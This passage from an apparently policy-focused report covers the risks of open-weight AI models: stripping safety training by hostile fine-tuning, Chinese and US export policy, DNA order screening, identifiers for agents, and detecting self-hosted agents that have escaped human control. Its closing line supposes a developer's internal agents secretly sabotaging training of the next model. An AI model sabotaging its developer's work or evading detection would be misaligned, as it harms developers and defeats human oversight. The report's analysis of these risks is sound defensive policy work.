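A developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data, leaving less for fine-tuning to bring back. Casper and colleagues cite one project whose filter used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when the developer removes a whole technical field. It works less well against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, and may be hard to apply to hacking because defenders need much of the same knowledge.

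A model can also use information that was filtered out of its training data if someone supplies it later. In an experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper. Many companies connect their models to scientific literature for ordinary reasons.

It is also uncertain how long filtering delays someone who retrains the model. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a filtered model and an unfiltered one on biology questions. The filtered model learned more slowly, but most of the difference disappeared when they rescaled some of its weights in a way that left its answers unchanged. On questions kept out of the fine-tuning, the gap fell from about 15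 percentage points to 6. This shows that a model can look resistant in one test for reasons that an attacker can easily remove. It doesn't show that filtering is useless, because the runs were short and the model was fairly small.

Other safeguards train a model to keep refusing harmful requests even after someone alters it, but the evidence on these is less encouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more complete and convincing answers. For every model, at least one kind of tampering pushed the score above 0.74 while reducing general ability by no more than 10%.

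Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each attack on each model, so a careless attacker might have less success. Most of their models were also much smaller than Amazon's Ergo. But Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from earlier work. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers usually break them within several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Filtering may stop people who lack suitable data or expertise, but no current method can guarantee that a published model stays safe.

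### China's draft export controls

China produces most of the best open-weight models, so its rules on releasing them affect companies everywhere. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. One reason the commerce ministry gave was misuse against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

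The draft would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold, and that the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models had passed the second, including Kimi K3. The third is vague because the draft doesn't specify which rankings count.

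Some exports would be banned altogether. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI that generates and adapts malicious code, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

The draft is less strict about open-source releases. It exempts technology that is already public, and developers that want to publish restricted technology may get "automatic authorisation". According to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, a ministry spokesperson implied that developers could report a release and go ahead immediately. But no such procedure exists yet for technology, and automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. Colville expects the government to use the system mainly for monitoring, though officials could later use it to delay or block a release. ChinaTalk notes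 that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

China's expanded export controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). One part has been in force since 16 October, requiring exporters to register before they export any listed technology. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) says that licensing a model's weights to foreign users requires registration, and warns companies not to assume that the proposed exemptions already apply.

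Under the draft, a foreign customer could use a restricted model through an online service without a licence, but deploying it on infrastructure outside China would count as an export. The ministry made an exception for "lightweight" local use, which Colville thinks could include compressed models on a single server. The drug maker could keep any Chinese model it already had, but might have to wait for the next version.

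Some Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their newest models' hacking abilities before release, and that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The proposed ban can't explain all of this caution, because Z.ai had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August, two months before the proposal. Epoch AI later found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, so a review before release doesn't necessarily remove a dangerous ability.

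### What the United States does about open weights

US policy favours publishing model weights. A White House official described the administration's policy in November as "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Even the former AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights from its export controls. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if applied at the right points.

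The administration has also set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that these reviews would not cover open models. This seems the wrong way round, because a developer can still correct a problem that reviewers miss in a closed model, while reviewers have only one chance to catch a problem in an open-weight model.

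Many companies want loose rules. Microsoft and Palantir signed a letter by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, against "premature restrictions". Anthropic refused to sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that sufficiently capable open-weight models could help people make biological weapons. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells more chips if more companies run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

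US officials are more worried about Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan to make companies post on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Two House committee chairs want to go further and bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Both proposals would apply wherever the model runs, so they could affect a company that hosts one itself. But officials would have trouble catching a company that used a Chinese model internally and didn't disclose it.

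### How much harm does one more release add?

People who disagree about open weights often disagree about marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term includes harm that people could already do with textbooks, search engines and public models. If a criminal can download GLM-5.2, another model with the same abilities may add almost nothing. OpenAI made a similar comparison before it published gpt-oss-120b, and found that even its deliberately harmful version was at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models.

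Restrictions in one country may also do little to change which models are available. Just Security argues that if the United States stopped developing open-weight models, it probably wouldn't slow China's progress, and users around the world would turn to Chinese models. The International Center for Law & Economics also sees a benefit to set against the harm, because a mix of open and closed models helps defensive AI tools spread.

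The main weakness of this reasoning is that small increases compound. Suppose each new release raises the number of people capable of some attack by 10%. Each developer could truthfully say that its model changed little, but after ten releases the number would be 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰). Regulators would not see this cumulative increase if they compared each model only with the previous release, so they would also need to compare it with a fixed starting point.

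A model's size also matters. If a developer fitted Kimi K3's abilities into a model that ran on one gaming chip, the abilities wouldn't be new, but many more people could use them privately.

Marginal risk is a good argument against banning a model that only matches others, but a poor one for exempting all open-weight models from review, because some of them will be the first to make an ability freely available. Tech Policy Press similarly opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks. A government with few reviewers could concentrate on models that outperform all earlier open-weight models, or that match the best of them on much cheaper hardware.

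### Checking DNA orders

After a company has downloaded a model, outsiders can still intervene when the company needs something from them. Biology is the most important case. A chemist with a design for a toxin or virus still has to make it, and most laboratories buy their DNA made to order from specialist firms.

The seller screens an order by comparing the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and by checking whether the customer is genuine and has a good reason to order it. It can do both without knowing whether AI was involved.

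Screening is unreliable. MIT researchers reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 sellers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which they had ordered with the FBI's approval. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

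The law is also weak. In the United States, a 2024 framework required scientists with federal funding to buy from sellers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would require sellers to screen, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed it, so an American company without federal research money can probably still buy from a seller that doesn't screen. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and member states must still approve. Britain has voluntary guidance.

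A company could also avoid ordering short pieces of DNA by buying a benchtop machine that makes them. Lawmakers would need to cover the sellers of these machines too, and perhaps require the machines to screen the DNA sequences users enter.

### Payments, accounts and other suppliers

Other suppliers already check their customers for reasons unrelated to AI. Under EU law, sellers of certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Banks must identify their account holders and report signs of money laundering. These duties apply whether the order comes from a person, an online AI service or a model on the customer's own server.

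Online accounts are a weaker checkpoint. A website may require a visitor to solve a puzzle or confirm a phone number, but an agent may be able to solve the puzzle, and an employee can lend the agent an account.

Outsiders can inspect code that programmers share in software repositories. The people who maintain a project can test proposed code and reject it without knowing who or what wrote it, but they can't inspect code that a company keeps for itself. One security engineer said in a 2026 study, discussed below, that programmers increasingly keep AI-altered code out of public projects because they don't trust its quality enough to put their names on it.

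### Identifying agents

A supplier might treat an order differently if it knew that an agent had placed it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared technical systems for this purpose. Some would link an agent to the person or company responsible for it. Others would shape how agents deal with people and each other, or help to detect and reverse harmful actions.

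An identifier could work much like a company seal:

1. The company registers with a trusted body, which checks its legal identity and records a public key.
2. The company's agent signs each order with the matching private key.
3. The supplier checks the signature and sees which company is responsible.
4. If something goes wrong, the supplier can contact the company, cancel the order or refuse further orders from that agent.

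The identifier could also carry the agent's spending limit or a certificate that someone had tested the agent. Payment firms have begun to build similar tools. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses signed records of what a customer has authorised an agent to buy.

This approach suits self-hosted AI because the identifier belongs to the company that owns the agent and works without an AI provider. Suppliers could encourage companies to use identifiers by refusing unidentified agents or giving them lower spending limits. But a signature shows only who is responsible. The company could change the model behind the identifier every day, and an agent that used an employee's browser and password could pass as the employee.

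### What outsiders can detect

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether investigators could find a self-hosted agent without help from the company or its suppliers. It examines whether analysts could use public information to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. The paper draws on a review of earlier research and interviews with 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and AI safety.

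Bollinger and colleagues' best method for detecting AI agents is to watch internet traffic to the few companies that run leading models, because an agent that depends on an online model must contact it for every step of its reasoning. This doesn't work for an agent that runs entirely on its owner's hardware. They conclude that outsiders can see "close to zero" traces of such an agent. The main exceptions are code it contributes to public projects and data that employees accidentally leak. When it uses the internet, it can look like a person browsing.

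Some of the experts thought this wasn't urgent because models on consumer hardware were still weak. One described local models on machines costing less than $5,000 as "really not that smart". That reasoning hardly applies to companies with more powerful hardware. Another expert said a leading model needs at least 8 to 16 chips, and the drug maker has 16.

Since nobody watches local agents from outside, Bollinger and colleagues cite Chan's work on the value of incident reports from people who deal with these agents. A supplier that received 40 identical orders overnight might have the only outside record that an agent had malfunctioned. Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, but they depend on somebody recognising the problem and choosing to report it, and no authority has committed to investigating.

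The study is a first attempt based on interviews and literature, and its methods haven't been tested on a confirmed case. Its conclusion about local agents is still convincing, because outsiders can't observe an agent that sends nothing out.

### One order from the drug maker

Suppose a chemist at the drug maker needs a gene of 1,200 DNA letters to produce an enzyme. The company's purchasing agent chooses a seller, fills in the order form and pays. A careful seller could check several things before it ships:

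| Check | What the seller learns | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account | The company exists and runs a laboratory at the delivery address | Which employee wanted the gene, unless it asks |
| Sequence | Whether the gene resembles one from a known pathogen or toxin | What the chemist plans to do with it |
| Agent's identifier | Software placed the order, and the company accepts responsibility | Which model made the decision, or whether its filter was on |
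| Payment | The account belongs to the company and the price is within the agent's limit | Whether a human approved the purchase |
| Past orders | Whether the order is unusual for this customer | What the company bought from other sellers |

If the sequence resembled part of a toxin, the seller could phone the company's safety officer before making anything. The call might reveal an innocent research project, a mistake by the agent or a chemist acting alone. It wouldn't help if the safety officer was involved in the plan. Someone could also divide a dangerous design among several sellers so that none saw enough to worry. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for sellers to share information about suspicious customers, which would help with split orders.

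Checks on ordinary orders are easier. The drug maker's solvent supplier, for example, has years of past orders to compare with a new one. If the agent asked for ten times the usual amount, the supplier could hold the delivery and call a person. Suppliers have a commercial reason to do this, since a customer may refuse to pay for an obvious mistake.

### Using the months before an ability spreads

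Screening DNA orders is an example of adaptation, which means making society less vulnerable to AI instead of trying to keep the AI away from people. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that adaptation will become more important as training costs fall and more developers can reach any given level of ability. It divides adaptation measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. If people use AI to write e-mails that steal passwords, for example, a government could prosecute the senders, and a company could require a second login step and keep backups to limit the damage if an attacker still got in.

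In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the period between when an AI ability first appears and when it becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". Trying to stop the spread altogether would require ever more intrusive controls on computing, so Toner recommends using the buffer to prepare. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also include preparation across society among the measures that could make open-weight models safer, along with technical safeguards and new standards.

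Most estimates put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones, and some are shorter. The usable time is shorter still, because defenders first have to notice the new ability. Some defences fit into this period, but many don't:

| Defence | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| Warning organisations about software flaws and fixing them | Often days to months, though some users never install the fix |
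| Replacing the US rules on DNA screening | Officials had 90 days and missed the deadline |
| Applying the EU's rules on hiring software | The EU added 16 months to the original start date |
| Building counters into new AI chips | 18 months to four years of development, plus about four years to spread |

Software security is the best case for adaptation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before others had a similar model. The buffer for this ability has been longer than the average lag might suggest, since Kimi K3 still scored well below Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench hacking test months later. But fixes must also reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws. Given GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, browser makers would have to deliver updates faster.

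A few months are enough to update DNA screening software, as the work on redesigned toxins showed, but rarely enough to pass a law that makes every DNA seller use it. Governments would therefore have to start legislating before a dangerous ability appears, relying on forecasts that may be wrong. Screening is worth having even if the forecasts are wrong, because it also protects against people who don't use AI.

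### Harms that never leave the company

Suppliers can check only what they are sent. If a manager asked the drug maker's model to choose which employees to dismiss, or to search employees' messages for complaints about the company, no outside firm would receive an order or a payment. The dismissed employees might never learn that a model had suggested their dismissal, and rejected applicants are in a similar position.

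Dangerous research can also stay inside the company. A drug maker may already have the chemicals and equipment to make a toxin, so a chemist who got instructions from the model wouldn't need to buy anything extra. DNA screening would be irrelevant, and the solvent supplier would see only normal orders.

Adaptation does little for the people affected by these uses. Software updates and DNA screening protect outsiders from attack, but they don't protect employees from unfair decisions by their employer. If a leading AI developer's internal agents sabotaged the training of its next model, they could do so without placing an order, opening an account or sending a message to anyone outside the company.
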